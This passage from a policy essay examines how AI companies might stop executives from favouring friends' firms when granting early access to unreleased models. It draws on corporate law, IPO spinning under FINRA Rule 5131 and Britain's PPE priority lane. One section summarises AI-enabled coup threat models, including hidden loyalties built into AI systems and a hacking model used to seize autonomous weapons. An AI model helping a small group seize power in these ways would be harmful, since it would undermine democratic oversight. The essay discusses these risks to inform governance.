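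If founders control the votes and the head of product is their old friend, a board the founders helped choose would decide whether to sue her for favouring her own network. Other shareholders could not vote the directors out, so they would have to go to court. Courts presume that independent directors are disinterested, which would make the shareholders' case harder.

Section 144 has separate rules for deals that benefit a controlling shareholder. If Meta gave early access to a start-up that Zuckerberg owned, the deal would have to be fair unless disinterested directors or shareholders had approved it. Approval by directors would have to come from a committee of at least two with the power to reject the deal. Approval by shareholders would count only if Meta had made the deal conditional on their vote. These rules would not apply to a favour for his old college friend unless Zuckerberg himself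 got something out of it.

Companies can also choose another state's law. SpaceX, the parent of xAI, moved its legal home from Delaware to Texas in 2024. Since 2025, Texas has let listed companies require shareholders to own up to 3% of the shares before they can sue on the company's behalf. At a company worth $1 trillion, a 3% stake would cost $30 billion, so a small investor who discovered a favour could do little about it alone.

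### Why the AI statutes do not fill the gap

Governments wrote the new laws on frontier AI to prevent disasters. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, sets the threshold for catastrophic risk at more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and report serious safety incidents to the state. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also covers severe harm from frontier models. The EU's AI Act requires the makers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, or large-scale harm to the public.

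Favouritism in early access mostly hurts competitors and shareholders, so it falls outside these aims. It could become a safety matter if an executive chose a friend's firm to test a model for dangerous abilities and the firm missed something. SB 53 comes closest to covering this case because it requires large developers to summarise how far outside evaluators were involved in assessing a new model. It does not require them to explain how they chose the evaluators or disclose whether anyone at the company had a tie to them.

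SB 53 also protects certain employees who report a catastrophic danger or a violation of SB 53. That protection would not normally cover an employee who reported that the head of product had favoured a former employer. The employee would have to rely on California's general whistleblower law, which protects reports of illegal conduct and might not cover a report of a favour that broke only company policy.

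## Proposals for governing who gets access

Company and securities law would not cover most favours to friends and former employers, so preventing them is largely up to AI companies. Researchers and campaigners have proposed rules that could help, though most were addressing other dangers, such as a coup or an executive's private investments. A company would have to combine their ideas with ordinary corporate practice to stop the head of product in the invented case from giving her old firm access to a model six weeks early.

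### Power in the hands of a few

In 2025 Forethought, a research group that studies how advanced AI could change society, published a report on how a small group could use AI to seize power. *The Coup That Arrived Early*, a later critique, summarises the dangers in the report. Leaders could run an AI workforce loyal only to them, someone could build hidden loyalties into AI systems, or a few people could have exclusive access to superhuman skill in hacking, weapons development and strategy. Forethought argued that, together, these could make a coup possible even in an established democracy.

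Giving a model to more people protects against a seizure of power only if the recipients are independent of the person who chose them. If a chief executive gave a restricted model to five companies, all run by people he has known since university, his company could point to five separate recipients, although the five might well act together. Forethought's warning is therefore a reason to ask about executives' friendships as well as their shareholdings.

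*How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, applied the warning to Anthropic's Mythos. It singled out a scenario in which a group uses a strong enough hacking model to disable some of a country's autonomous weapons and seize others. The scenario assumes that armed forces have widely deployed fully autonomous weapons, so it does not describe what a Glasswing partner could do in 2026. But it suggests that who holds such a model could become a matter of national security.

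*AI Behind Closed Doors*, a 2025 primer by the evaluation group Apollo Research, warned that power could build up undetected while companies use models only internally, and it recommended ways to govern that use. But a company that counted only its own staff as internal users could follow such rules and still let an executive give the model to a friend's firm.

### Campaigns about executives' interests

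*The OpenAI Files* (2025) dealt with conflicts of interest more directly. Two campaign groups, the Midas Project and the Tech Oversight Project, published this collection of documents and press reports in June 2025. Fortune (2025) noted that media outlets had already reported much of the material. The groups wanted companies like OpenAI to vet their leaders carefully "for integrity and conflicts of interest". Vetting a new leader would reveal existing shareholdings and board seats, but conflicts over early access can arise each time a company chooses testers, often years after it hired the person who selects them.

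The House Oversight Committee (2026) wrote to Sam Altman in May about an investigation into nonprofit corporations that invest in start-ups. It was concerned that executives or directors could use charitable money to raise the value of companies in which they had an interest. The letter does not establish wrongdoing. Early access could also raise a start-up's value without any use of charitable money, but the committee's stated concern was with investments.

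Fan and Nguyen (2025), in *Novel Corporate Governance Structures*, studied OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and described an insular world in which the same venture firms and large technology companies back one another's investments. They proposed changing corporate law to require AI start-ups to have a safety committee on the board. The requirement would cover unlisted companies, which Nasdaq's rules do not. But a safety committee might never check whether executives were giving their friends early access to models.

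### The case for letting more outsiders in

Some AI safety researchers want outside groups to have models as good as those that company staff use. They expect the gap in access to widen as companies hold models back, release them later, add safeguards that block some research, or charge more than small groups can pay. According to *Does Frontier AI Strengthen Cyber Defense?* (2026), a study of Project Glasswing, outside researchers had no access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview and could use only public models. On one cybersecurity test, Mythos Preview scored 57.2, against 38.1 for Anthropic's best public model at the time and 40.7 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. People outside the programme had to use a much weaker model to guess what attackers might soon be able to do.

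A company that gives outsiders early and deep access could easily end up choosing people its staff already know, because safety testing is a small field. A researcher who left an AI company to found an evaluation group may be both the best-qualified applicant and a friend of the person who reads the application. If she still shares a chat channel with her old colleagues, she can ask for a model in one message, while an equally able group in São Paulo has to find out whom to ask. A ban on friends would exclude some of the best testers, but without any rule, nobody could tell whether she got the model through her work or her contacts.

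The purpose of the access matters too. A company can check an evaluator's findings about its model, so a weak report should count against her next time. A group that uses the model to speed up its own work gets something closer to a gift, and its results may not show much about whether it deserved the place. The choice of process also depends on how many groups should get access. Someone who thinks three to five outside groups could do most of the useful work will want a short list, which staff can draw up quickly and fill with people they know. There is more reason to want open applications if one expects good work from fifty groups.

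Other critics object to a company making the choice at all. *Artificial Intelligence as Game Changer in Cybersecurity* (2026) complained that no African organisation was in the Mythos programme and that no policy adopted in Addis Ababa, Nairobi or Pretoria could change that. It added that once similar models spread, attackers would benefit first because they need nobody's approval, and under-resourced defenders would benefit later. Anthropic has not named most of its partners, so outsiders cannot easily verify that none is African.

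### Where the controls come from

Three papers from 2026 contain procedures that a company could adapt. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) is the only one about access. It would give organisations access to the most capable models based on their legitimate need and the consequences of misuse. The company would check their identity and log their use, so that it could trace all use to an accountable party, and it would be able to cut them off. The log would show who used the model, but not necessarily which of the company's employees had approved their access.

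*Who Can Say No?* (Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues, 2026) proposes that AI companies write a record before every consequential decision. It would name the person who decided and include who supplied the evidence, who objected and whether the company could still reverse the decision. The outcome would be added later. The proposal was written with decisions such as whether to release a model in mind, but giving an outside firm a hacking tool could be consequential too.

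*Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) proposes giving outside auditors deep, secure access to confidential information so they can check companies' safety and security practices and verify companies' claims about them.

The table shows where ten possible controls come from. "Corporate practice" means companies already use the control for other conflicts, such as contracts with a director's relatives.

| Control | What it requires | Origin |
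|---|---|---|
| Published criteria | Applicants can read what would qualify them | Proposed for AI access, and partly in use |
| Declaration of ties | Decision-makers report their links to applicants | Corporate practice |
| Cooling-off period | Staff stay out of decisions about recent employers | Government ethics rules |
| Recusal | People with a tie leave the decision | Corporate practice |
| Disinterested committee | People without a tie decide | Corporate practice; Fan and Nguyen propose a board committee for AI safety |
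| Access register | The company records who got a model early, who proposed and approved them, and why | Combines traceable access from *MAIAM* with the decision record of Rosenbacke and colleagues |
| Simultaneous release | Rivals in the same tier start together | Stock-market rules on disclosure |
| Audit | An outsider checks decisions against the rules | Proposed for AI safety and security by *Frontier AI Auditing* |
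| Board reporting | Directors see figures and exceptions | Corporate practice |
| Protected internal reporting | Staff can object without punishment | Corporate practice; proposed for AI decisions by Rosenbacke and colleagues |

### Criteria before names

The team running an access programme would write its criteria before contacting anyone, including the number of places and the weight of each factor. Someone outside the team, such as a company lawyer, would approve the criteria, and the company would publish them with a date. An auditor would later compare the recipients with the criteria. A firm that did not qualify would lose its place unless the company had recorded a reason for an exception, and whoever approved the exception would have to explain it.

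AI companies can evidently publish conditions for researchers' access. *After the Award* (Lavinda, 2026) examined ten academic access programmes, six of them run by AI companies, and found that nine published at least one condition for getting in. However, six did not state how long access lasted, and seven reported no measure of use or results. A company that does not track results cannot find out whether the applicants its staff recommended did better work than the rest.

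Criteria can also look neutral but favour a friend. If a company demands experience with at least three of its earlier unreleased models, only firms it has already invited can qualify. The lawyer approving the criteria could ask the team to show that a reasonable number of firms, say twenty, could meet each condition, and to justify any condition that fewer could meet.

### Declaring ties and cooling off

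Everyone who could propose, score or approve an applicant would fill in a form at the start of each round, and again after seeing the applicants' names. They would list relatives, close friends, recent employers, shareholdings and any talks about a job. An ethics officer would keep the forms and check them against public sources such as company registers and professional profiles. An employee who hid a tie would face discipline even if the applicant deserved access, and someone else would reconsider the application.

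Directors who don't know what an executive owns can hardly know which decisions that executive should stay out of, which is one reason to require declarations of interests. *Sam Altman's outside bets raise fresh conflict questions as OpenAI nears IPO* (Business Today, 2026), citing The Wall Street Journal, reports that some of the directors who voted to remove Altman in 2023 felt they knew too little about his start-up investments to assess his conflicts. Those directors had an interest in justifying their vote, and the account does not show that his investments influenced OpenAI's decisions.

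In a small field, staff might declare so many acquaintances that the ethics officer stops reading the disclosure forms. The company could limit the form to ties that would lead to recusal and replace "close friend" with questions that have factual answers, such as whether the employee has been on holiday with the applicant's founder in the past three years. An employee could still lie, but other people would have seen the facts she was lying about.

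A cooling-off period needs less judgement. For example, the company could keep staff out of decisions about any firm they had worked for in the previous two years, and its personnel department could check the dates. US federal ethics rules treat a former employer as a possible source of bias for one year. Either period would cover the head of product, who left her old firm last year. She may know things about the firm that would help the company decide, so the rule could let her answer written questions, with her answers kept on file, but bar her from scoring the application or voting on it.

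The company should also guard against executives who favour a recipient in the hope of a job there. It could require recipients to report if, within a year of being selected, they hire anyone who took part in the decision. A report would not prove a bargain, but it would prompt the ethics officer to review the decision. The rule would not cover anyone hired after the year ended.

### Who decides instead

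When someone declares a conflict of interest, the ethics officer would remove them from the meeting, the shared folder and the chat channel, and record the time and the name of their replacement. The replacement should not report to the recused person. If the recused person joined the discussion anyway, the company would cancel the decision and have other people make a new one.

Difficult cases would go to a committee of three: a security specialist, someone from another department and an outsider. Rosenbacke and colleagues suggest that the pay and promotion of whoever challenges a decision must not depend on its going through. That would rule out a sales director with a target to meet, even one with no friends among the applicants. The committee would give refused applicants a reason, and a different panel would hear appeals.

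Most applications would not need to go to a committee. Ordinary reviewers could approve a firm that clearly met the published criteria and had no tie to anyone involved. If 200 firms applied, ten had a declared tie and another 15 wanted an exception, the committee would review 25. Committees are often criticised as slow, and limiting their caseload would reduce delays when attackers may be about to find the same flaws. Anthropic's two-day target for its lowest tier could then still hold for most applicants.

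Emergencies would need a faster route. A senior executive with no tie to the firm could grant access for 14 days after recording the reason in writing. The committee would review the grant within a week, and access would end automatically unless it agreed to an extension. The head of product could not use this route for her old firm. If a company made 30 of its 50 grants as emergencies, its directors should ask whether the executives were avoiding the committee.

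Anthropic's April list of partners was urgent, but many of them had already used Mythos Preview for weeks before the announcement. Writing a page of selection criteria in advance would hardly have delayed anyone.

A harder problem is who chooses the committee. In a comment on *AI-enabled coups*, Forethought's summary of its argument on LessWrong, a reader imagined, without endorsing the idea, a cynical world in which leaders use safeguards to install their allies as supervisors. A founder could easily do the same on a smaller scale by filling the access committee with old friends. This would be harder if independent directors appointed the outside member for a fixed term and members declared ties to the company's executives as well as to the applicants. At Anthropic, the trust could make the appointment. At Meta, where Mark Zuckerberg has most of the votes, any director who made it would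 ultimately depend on him for their seat. If legislators extended it to access, a law like the one Fan and Nguyen propose would at least stop a founder from abolishing the committee.

### The access register

An access register is a dated record of who received a model early, who proposed them, and who approved them and why. The programme manager would open an entry when someone first suggested a firm, so the register would also include rejected firms. If the head of product proposed her former employer, for example, the entry might show that she proposed it on 3 March, that she had worked there until the previous year, that it scored 61 out of 100 against a rival's 78, and that the committee rejected it.

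Rosenbacke and colleagues warn that a company can log an objection too late to change the decision and still have a record showing that dissent was heard. To prevent this, the company's systems could refuse to open an account for an outside user until the register entry is complete. An executive who wanted to skip the process would then need help from an engineer, who would have to break a rule too.

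A public register of firms with early access would show thieves whom to target, but outsiders can check the process without knowing every name. Rosenbacke and colleagues propose that a supervisor read each record in full and that the public get a summary, with a stated reason and time limit for anything withheld. For example, an AI company could report that it gave access to 50 firms, of which its staff had proposed 18, four had ties to someone at the company and two were admitted as emergencies. The auditor would see the names, and the company could publish them after the model's general release, except those of firms that showed they would still be in danger.

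Thieves might also try to steal the register, so most staff would see only a code number for each firm. A company's lawyers may worry that shareholders could use the register as evidence in a lawsuit. But the register would also help an honest executive show that she had treated her old firm like any other.

### Starting on the same day

Under simultaneous release, all approved firms in a tier would get the model on the same day, with the same abilities and the same credits per user. The company would tell them the date in advance, and the engineers who opened the accounts would log when they did so. If one firm got in early, the company would tell its competitors and compensate them, for example with free use or a longer preview of the next model. A US rule applies a similar idea to listed companies, barring them from giving important news to favoured investors before the public.

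A hospital that could start repairing its systems today should not have to wait a month for a bank to finish its paperwork. The company could therefore admit firms in batches every two weeks and require only direct competitors, such as two security vendors, to start together. If one competitor was ready and the other was not, the first would wait for the next batch, but no longer. An exception for a trading firm that wanted to test a model's market skills would be harder to justify, because nobody's safety depends on its starting early.

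Equal start dates do not guarantee equal use. Lavinda had a research workspace with 25 seats and asked her university whether her team could use it. Eighteen days later she had received only an automatic ticket. This is one case at one institution, but similar delays could let a large bank with an experienced legal department start work on the first day while a small firm is still looking for someone to sign the contract. Sending the contract and security requirements a few weeks before the start date would narrow the gap.

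### Audits and reports to the board

Each year, an outside auditor would sample entries from the register and check whether the firms met the criteria, whether the staff involved had declared their ties and whether access began after approval. A random sample could easily miss a single favour. If the auditor checked ten of a company's 50 grants at random, it would have about a 69% chance of picking at least one of five grants with hidden ties, but only a 20% chance of picking the grant if there were just one. It would catch more by checking every emergency grant, every exception and every firm that an executive had proposed, and then sampling the rest. To recognise hidden ties, it would also have to compare career histories and interview staff, as well as look for signatures.

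*Frontier AI Auditing* describes audits of safety and security. Such an audit could include access if a company claimed, for example, that it had chosen partners for their role in protecting critical software. The auditor could test that claim against the register. The audit would not obviously cover businesses that try a new model before launch to see how it handles legal work or trading, so a company would have to add those to the auditor's instructions.

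The auditor would report to the audit committee, and management would give the same committee quarterly figures on approvals, refusals, recusals and emergencies. The directors would record what they did about any problem. If they saw an executive repeatedly propose former colleagues and did nothing, they would at least be unable to claim later that they had not been told. A breach could lead to a warning, a smaller bonus or dismissal, and a firm that knew it had been favoured could lose its access.

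Reviewers should judge a decision to grant access by the information available at the time. If an unknown firm had good references but found no flaws, reviewers should not penalise the person who approved it. Rosenbacke and colleagues compare judging these decisions by their results to judging surgeons by their death rates, which encourages them to turn away the sickest patients. In an access programme, it would encourage staff to pick only large, famous companies, and start-ups without connections would lose out again.

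### Protecting people who object

An employee who suspected an executive of favouring a contact would report it to someone outside that executive's chain of command, such as the audit committee or an outside law firm. The recipient would log the complaint, investigate and reply within a fixed time, perhaps 30 days. The audit committee would see how many complaints were made and how they ended. Anyone who punished the employee for reporting would face discipline, even if the complaint turned out to be wrong.

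The company's policy would also have to list breaches of the access rules as valid grounds for a complaint, because whistleblower laws mostly protect reports of illegal conduct. Confidentiality agreements would need an exception for complaints about access, because these would have to name firms and models.

Rosenbacke and colleagues point to Toyota's assembly lines, where any worker can pull a cord to stop production and nobody may punish them for it. An AI company could let an employee's reasoned objection pause a single grant of access for 48 hours while the committee reviewed it. An employee could abuse this to hold up a firm they disliked, but the delay would be short and would not affect other firms, and the register would show who repeatedly raised objections that were not upheld.

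### Favours outside the system

Strict rules may also lead executives to grant favours in secret. The head of product could run her old firm's code through her own staff account, demonstrate the model on her laptop or tell a friend what it can do. If the official process for granting access took two months, well-meaning employees might take the same shortcuts.

Some of this would leave evidence. Staff accounts produce logs, and a security team could look for large amounts of outside code. The company could also discipline her more easily for these shortcuts than for a biased choice, because it would have to prove only that she broke its security rules, not why. That only works if the company enforces its rules against senior people. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers who, by its account, had mishandled sensitive information. An executive who did the same for a friend's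 start-up would have to expect the same treatment.

None of the controls in the table would detect an executive describing a model to a friend over dinner. The friend would gain less from this than from access to the model, because a start-up cannot build or test a product with only a description. The advance knowledge would be most valuable for trading shares, where insider-trading law might apply.

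## Evidence from other scarce goods handed out by insiders

AI companies have published nothing on how well controls on early access work, so the best evidence comes from other fields where insiders hand out something scarce. In the late 1990s, US investment banks gave underpriced shares to executives of companies whose business they wanted. In 2020, the British government bought protective equipment for hospitals partly through a priority lane for suppliers that politicians and officials had recommended. Most of what outsiders know about either practice comes from the lawsuits and official investigations that followed.

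### Cheap shares for clients' executives

When a company first sells shares to the public, it hires an investment bank to help set the price and choose the buyers. The price is usually low enough for the shares to rise on their first day of trading, so people who buy at the offer price make a quick profit. In the US, the first-day rise averaged 7% in the 1980s but more than 65% in 1999 and 2000, when a bank could give someone a large profit by letting them buy at the offer price.

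Some banks gave shares to the executives who would choose their own company's next bank. The practice became known as spinning because the executives often sold, or "spun", the shares at once. At Credit Suisse First Boston (CSFB), these executives had "Friend of Frank" accounts, named after the head of the bank's technology group. Regulators found that the group opened the accounts for senior decision-makers who could influence which bank their company hired. They also found that the group ignored the bank's usual tests, such as how much money the customer kept there, and considered ways to cut off executives who changed jobs. CSFB settled in 2003 without admitting or denying the findings.

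*The Economic Consequences of IPO Spinning* (Liu and Ritter, 2009) measured how spinning affected the executives' own companies. It studied 196 companies that went public between 1996 and 2000 through CSFB, Deutsche Morgan Grenfell or Salomon Smith Barney. At 56 of them, the bank had also given executives shares in other companies' offerings. Liu and Ritter identified these executives from a spreadsheet used as evidence in a criminal trial, a list in a newspaper and documents they requested from the New York attorney general.

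Shares in the 56 companies rose about 23 percentage points more on their first day of trading than shares in similar companies, which means the 56 had sold their shares too cheaply. Liu and Ritter estimate that this cost each company $17 million on average, about 13 times the roughly $1.3 million its executives together made from the shares the bank gave them.

Companies whose executives had received favours were also less likely to change banks. By the end of 2001, 54 of the 196 companies had sold more shares to the public. Of the 36 whose executives had received no favours, 11 (31%) changed banks for the second sale, compared with one (6%) of the 18 whose executives had received them.

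Those percentages are based on very few companies. If two more of the favoured companies had changed banks, their switching rate would have been 17%. Liu and Ritter calculate that chance alone would produce a gap as wide as the one they found about 4% of the time. The effect was weaker for other business, such as mergers and bond sales, where 47% of favoured companies stayed with their bank, against 37% of the others. That difference could easily be due to chance.

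The price effect is barely statistically significant within the 196 companies, but it is clearer in a comparison of all 2,285 offerings of the period. A more serious doubt is whether the favours caused the effect, since banks may have courted the executives of companies whose shares were going to rise sharply anyway. Liu and Ritter answer that banks generally promised the favours when a company was choosing its bank, before anyone knew how the shares would do, and that some favoured companies' shares fell on the first day.

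They also ran a statistical adjustment for this problem and got almost the same result. The adjustment assumes, in part, that being in the same state as the bank's spinning desk made personal contact more likely but did not itself affect a company's share price. That assumption is questionable for Californian technology companies in 1999. Ritter had also worked as a paid consultant to the New York attorney general's office, which brought cases against five executives over spinning, though he disclosed this on the paper's first page.

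The executives who took the shares owned, on average, 23% of their own company before it went public, so the low price cost them about $3.9 million, three times what they gained from the shares. Liu and Ritter suggest that the loss was less vivid because it was money the executives never received, that they may not have known how large it was, and that people whose wealth was tied up in unsold shares valued the cash. Owning a large part of a company therefore did not stop its executives from making a bad decision for it. The Anthropic founders each own a little over 1% of their company, and most AI executives who choose testers probably own far less.

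In AI, the closest equivalent of the favoured executive would be the person who picks the early users. Suppose a venture fund lets an AI company's vice-president invest in its most sought-after start-ups on the same terms as its own partners. A few months later, she puts two of the fund's companies on a list of testers. The fund never mentioned a model, and she may honestly believe she chose them on merit. Among 336 finance chiefs whose companies tried to go public between 2000 and 2002, only 8.5% told researchers that a bank's reputation for spinning had been an important reason to choose it.

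Liu and Ritter could measure both the favour and the harm in money, because shares trade on the first day and the closing price is public. Nobody could repeat their study for early access to AI models, because that access has no market price and nobody can count the flaws that a rejected firm would have found.

### A ban that does not depend on motive

In 1997 the Wall Street Journal exposed spinning, in which banks gave sought-after new shares to company executives. In 2003 ten banks agreed to pay $1.4 billion to settle several complaints, including some about biased share research, and accepted a voluntary ban on giving such shares to executives and directors of public companies. Regulators had proposed a permanent rule in August 2002, but it took effect only in 2011. Even then, according to an SEC notice (2011), the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which oversees US brokerage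 firms, wanted to simplify the part on spinning and delay its start.

Spinning had mostly stopped in the US before the permanent rule was introduced. Liu and Ritter date the decline to 2000 and attribute it to the regulators' crackdown and a shortage of offerings worth spinning. It is therefore hard to know how much the rule has done to keep the practice from returning.

The text is still a useful model. FINRA's *5131. New Issue Allocations and Distributions* forbids a brokerage firm to give new shares to an executive officer or director of a public company, or of a private company above a certain size, in any of these circumstances:

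- The company is an investment banking client of the firm, or has paid it for such work in the past 12 months.
- The person allocating the shares knows, or has reason to know, that the firm expects to work for the company within the next three months.
- The firm gives the shares on the express or implied condition that the executive will send it business later.

Only the last of Rule 5131's conditions requires evidence of a bargain. If a bank worked for a company in March and allocates IPO shares to its finance chief in June, it has broken the rule, even if the banker meant only to be kind. A shareholder who sues an executive for disloyalty in Delaware may have to prove the executive's state of mind, but an investigator checking a bank under Rule 5131 can often rely on an invoice and the date of the allocation.

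An AI company could write its own version. It would bar anyone from approving early access for a firm if, in the past 12 months, that firm or one of its main investors had paid them, let them invest or discussed a job with them. It would also bar anyone who had reason to expect a job there within the next three months. This would cover some hoped-for benefits that the SEC's disclosure rule does not. It would not cover the head of product in the invented case if she only hoped to return to her old firm, since nobody there had given her a reason to expect an offer.

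Rule 5131 is weaker on personal ties. It covers people who live with an executive or depend on one for more than a quarter of their income, but not friends or financially independent siblings who live elsewhere. It also allows an account to receive shares if executives and their dependants together own no more than 25% of it.

The largest gap for friends is in the notes to the rule, which exempt shares that the company going public directs to particular buyers in writing, as long as the bank has no influence over the choice. Companies can therefore run "friends and family" programmes, which set aside part of the offering for people their executives know. Other researchers whom Liu and Ritter cite have argued that such programmes make executives accept a lower price, because they don't want to disappoint the people on the list. So FINRA restricts what banks can give to their clients' executives,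 but lets those executives' own company give cheap shares to their friends, which is much closer to an AI executive giving a friend's start-up an unreleased model.

FINRA also dropped a form of recusal. The original text would have required firms to have procedures for keeping "investment banking personnel" out of decisions about who gets new shares. FindKnowDo's *Proposal to Amend FINRA Rule on New Issue Allocations and Distributions* (2011) reports that FINRA wanted to delete this requirement because firms could read the phrase as barring the staff who organise a share sale from necessary parts of their job. The current rule does not include it. An AI company could have the same problem if it excluded everyone with a connection to any applicant, since the people who know the security industry well enough to judge applications have often worked in it.

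FINRA still requires some paperwork when banks allocate shares in a company going public. A bank may rely on an account holder's written statement about their positions for 12 months, unless it has reason to think the statement is wrong, and it must keep the records for three years after the allocation. The lead bank must also give the company's board, or its pricing committee, the names of the institutions that bought shares and the number each received. If AI companies did the same for early access, directors would see the names of the firms as well as the totals.

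A flat ban on selling shares to clients' executives costs a bank very little, because it can sell the same shares to a pension fund at the same price. Safety testing is a small field, so a ban on friends would exclude some of the best testers. A flat ban would therefore suit the places that an AI company gives to law firms or trading firms, where many candidates could do the job equally well. Recusal would work better for roles that need rare skills, such as safety testing.

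### Britain's priority lane for protective equipment

In spring 2020, British hospitals urgently needed masks, gowns and gloves, which other countries were also trying to buy. Emergency rules let public bodies buy without inviting competing bids. A team of about 450 people from several departments and the health service handled offers from more than 15,000 suppliers. It gave priority to offers that came through ministers' offices, members of Parliament, officials and senior health staff, because it thought these were more credible or more urgent.

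The National Audit Office, which audits the government's spending, compared the two lanes in its *Investigation into government procurement during the COVID-19 pandemic* (2020). By the end of July, 47 of the 493 suppliers in the priority lane had won contracts (9.5%), against 104 of the 14,892 in the ordinary lane (0.7%). Suppliers in the priority lane were nearly 14 times as likely to win one.

These figures do not show that officials lowered the standard for people with connections. Both lanes used the same eight-stage process, which included checks on the equipment and on the supplier's finances. The recommended suppliers may have been better, since a hospital director who forwards an offer has probably thought about whether the seller is genuine, or officials may have reached them sooner.

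Being reviewed first can matter a great deal when supply is limited. Suppose an AI company has 50 places and 1,000 applicants, 30% of whom meet its standard. Staff start with the 100 applicants that executives have recommended and approve the 30 who qualify. They then review the other 900 until they have filled the remaining 20 places. The approval rate is 30% for the recommended applicants and about 2% for the rest, a ratio of 13.5 to one, even though the recommended applicants were no better on average and reviewers applied the same standard throughout.

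The British records were too poor to show which explanation was right. The team's case system did not always record who had referred a supplier, which makes it hard to compare, say, the success rates of ministers' contacts and hospital managers' contacts. The auditors also found a supplier that had entered the priority lane by mistake.

The team also standardised its financial and company checks late, after it had given 71 suppliers contracts worth £1.5 billion. Health officials, whose department had spent the money only a few months earlier, told the auditors that 62 of these contracts had been delivered and three cancelled, and that only 0.5% of all the equipment the team had received had failed.

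The finding about ministers is the most useful one for AI companies. The auditors examined 20 contracts chosen because they looked high-risk. They found that ministers had properly declared any potential conflicts of interest, and found no evidence that ministers had helped choose suppliers or manage contracts. The priority lane could still give ministers' contacts an advantage without breaking the conflict rules, because a minister's office only had to pass on an offer.

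An AI executive could do the same by forwarding a friend's email to the access team with the words "worth a look". If he did not score the application or sign anything, he could truthfully tell an auditor that he stayed out of the decision. To prevent this, a company would have to count an introduction as taking part in the decision. The executive would declare the friendship when he forwarded the email, and the friend's firm would join the normal queue. Reviewers would not need to know who had introduced it.

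Declaration rules also need to cover decisions that involve more than one team. The British codes explained how to manage a minister's interests within one department, but not what to do when several departments bought jointly. A similar gap could open at an AI company if the research team ran safety testing, the sales team chose early customers, and each collected declarations only about its own list. A research director could then recommend her brother's firm to the sales team without either team noticing the conflict.

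Departments were also slow to publish their contracts. Government guidance recommended publishing basic details within 90 days, but departments did so for only a quarter of the 1,664 contracts worth more than £25,000 that they had awarded by the end of July. By 10 November, they had still not published 55% of them. Officials said, understandably, that they had put getting equipment to hospitals first. An AI company that promised to name its early users after a model's general release would also have more pressing work by then, such as preparing the next model. It would be more likely to keep the promise if someone outside the launch team had the names and a set date for publishing them.

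### What the court and the Covid-19 Inquiry decided

Two campaign groups, Good Law Project and EveryDoctor, took the health secretary to the High Court over nine contracts with three suppliers (*Good Law Project Ltd v The Secretary of State*, 2022). The largest was a £252.5 million contract with Ayanda for 200 million masks. The government argued that the emergency rules removed or reduced its duty to treat suppliers equally.

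The judge, Mrs Justice O'Farrell, disagreed. She ruled that the government had broken that duty by favouring suppliers simply because they were in the priority lane. However, the law firm Charles Russell Speechlys quotes her finding that the offers from the two lane suppliers in the case, Ayanda and PestFix, "justified priority treatment on [their] merits". It was therefore highly likely that they would have won the contracts anyway, and she declined to issue a declaration that the awards were unlawful. Good Law Project celebrated the ruling on the lane itself in *High Court finds Government PPE ‘VIP’ lane for politically connected suppliers ‘unlawful’* (2022), which quotes the judge's remark that her judgment was enough to mark the illegality.

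On her findings, neither company benefited from cronyism in the strict sense, because both had earned their priority. But the claim covered only contracts that the government had awarded, so it left out any supplier in the ordinary lane whose equally good offer went unread until the government had bought enough gowns. At an AI company, the equivalent would be a security firm that applied on the first day and met every criterion, but was refused because no places were left.

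The judge's decision also raises a problem for company rules. If an executive who breaks the process faces consequences only when the favoured firm turns out to be unqualified, he can safely help any friend whose firm is reasonably good. Companies therefore have a reason to discipline him for the breach even when the firm deserved its place.

Most of the legal reasoning does not apply to AI companies. The government lost because procurement regulations required it to treat suppliers equally, even in an emergency, whereas an AI company has no such general duty to the start-ups it rejects. A company could take on a similar duty by writing it into the published terms of its access programme, though its lawyers would probably advise against it.

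The UK's independent public inquiry into Covid-19, chaired by Baroness Hallett, reported on procurement in July 2026. In *Failures and systemic flaws left frontline workers without adequate PPE* (2026), she concluded that some suppliers had received favourable treatment because of their connections to the government. She had not identified cronyism or corruption by ministers or officials in the final contracting decisions, but she thought the high-priority lane for PPE offers should never have existed and must not be repeated. The published findings are incomplete because the Inquiry is withholding a chapter on one supplier, PPE Medpro, due to a continuing criminal investigation.

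Hallett did not accuse the lane's designers of bad motives. According to her statement on the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 5 Report*, officials set it up under intense pressure from ministers who wanted someone to deal with the offers of help. The Inquiry's *Module 5 'In Brief' summary* (2026) blames "a fundamental lack of readiness rather than ill-intention". The government had no tested plan for buying at that speed, so it had to invent one within days.

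Matt Hancock, health secretary at the time, told the Inquiry that criticism of the lane was "wholly naive" about the circumstances (The Independent, *Criticism of PPE contract system ‘wholly naive’, Hancock tells Covid inquiry*). He had an obvious interest in defending his department, but he was right that officials needed some way to sort 15,000 offers. Transparency International UK (2026), an anti-corruption group whose chief executive had given evidence, welcomed the report's description of the lane as "inherently biased towards those with connections to the UK government". The group had published similar conclusions earlier, so it also had a reason to stress the parts of the report that agreed with it.

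The Inquiry also found that almost £10 billion of the £14.9 billion spent on protective equipment was wasted. That figure covers all suppliers, and the Inquiry identified overbuying as one of the risks of waste, so the figure is weak evidence on whether suppliers in the priority lane were worse than others. It is also a poor basis for estimating what favouritism in early access might cost.

### Using contacts without a priority lane

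The British experience offers a way to keep the benefit of personal contacts. The Inquiry praised embassies and trade missions for using their contacts around the world to find suppliers. The problem arose when a connection also determined how quickly officials dealt with an offer. An AI company could encourage its executives to suggest good firms, then assess those firms on the same terms as strangers. *Procurement in a Nutshell*, a summary of the Inquiry's report by the law firm Ward Hadaway, similarly concludes that public buyers should assess every offer against the same objective criteria, without another priority lane.

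A company that cannot read every application at once has to decide where to start. The National Audit Office accepted that sorting suppliers by the strength of the evidence that they could deliver might save time. An AI company giving early access to a hacking model could ask applicants how many people rely on their software and how many engineers are available to repair it, then read the applications with the highest figures first. A regional water company with 2 million customers would come before a consultancy with 30 clients, even if the consultancy's founder had shared an office with the chief executive.

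Applicants might exaggerate, and a small firm with unusual skills would initially rank too low. Staff could correct for this by reading a random sample of the low-ranked applications at the same time as the top ones. If the sample contained many strong candidates, the company would learn that its ranking was poor while it still had places to give.

Smaller programmes may not need sorting. The British team had thousands of offers and hospitals that needed gowns within days, while a company choosing 20 law firms to try a new model might have 100 applications and a month to read them. Its executives could hardly claim they had to start with their friends' firms to save time.

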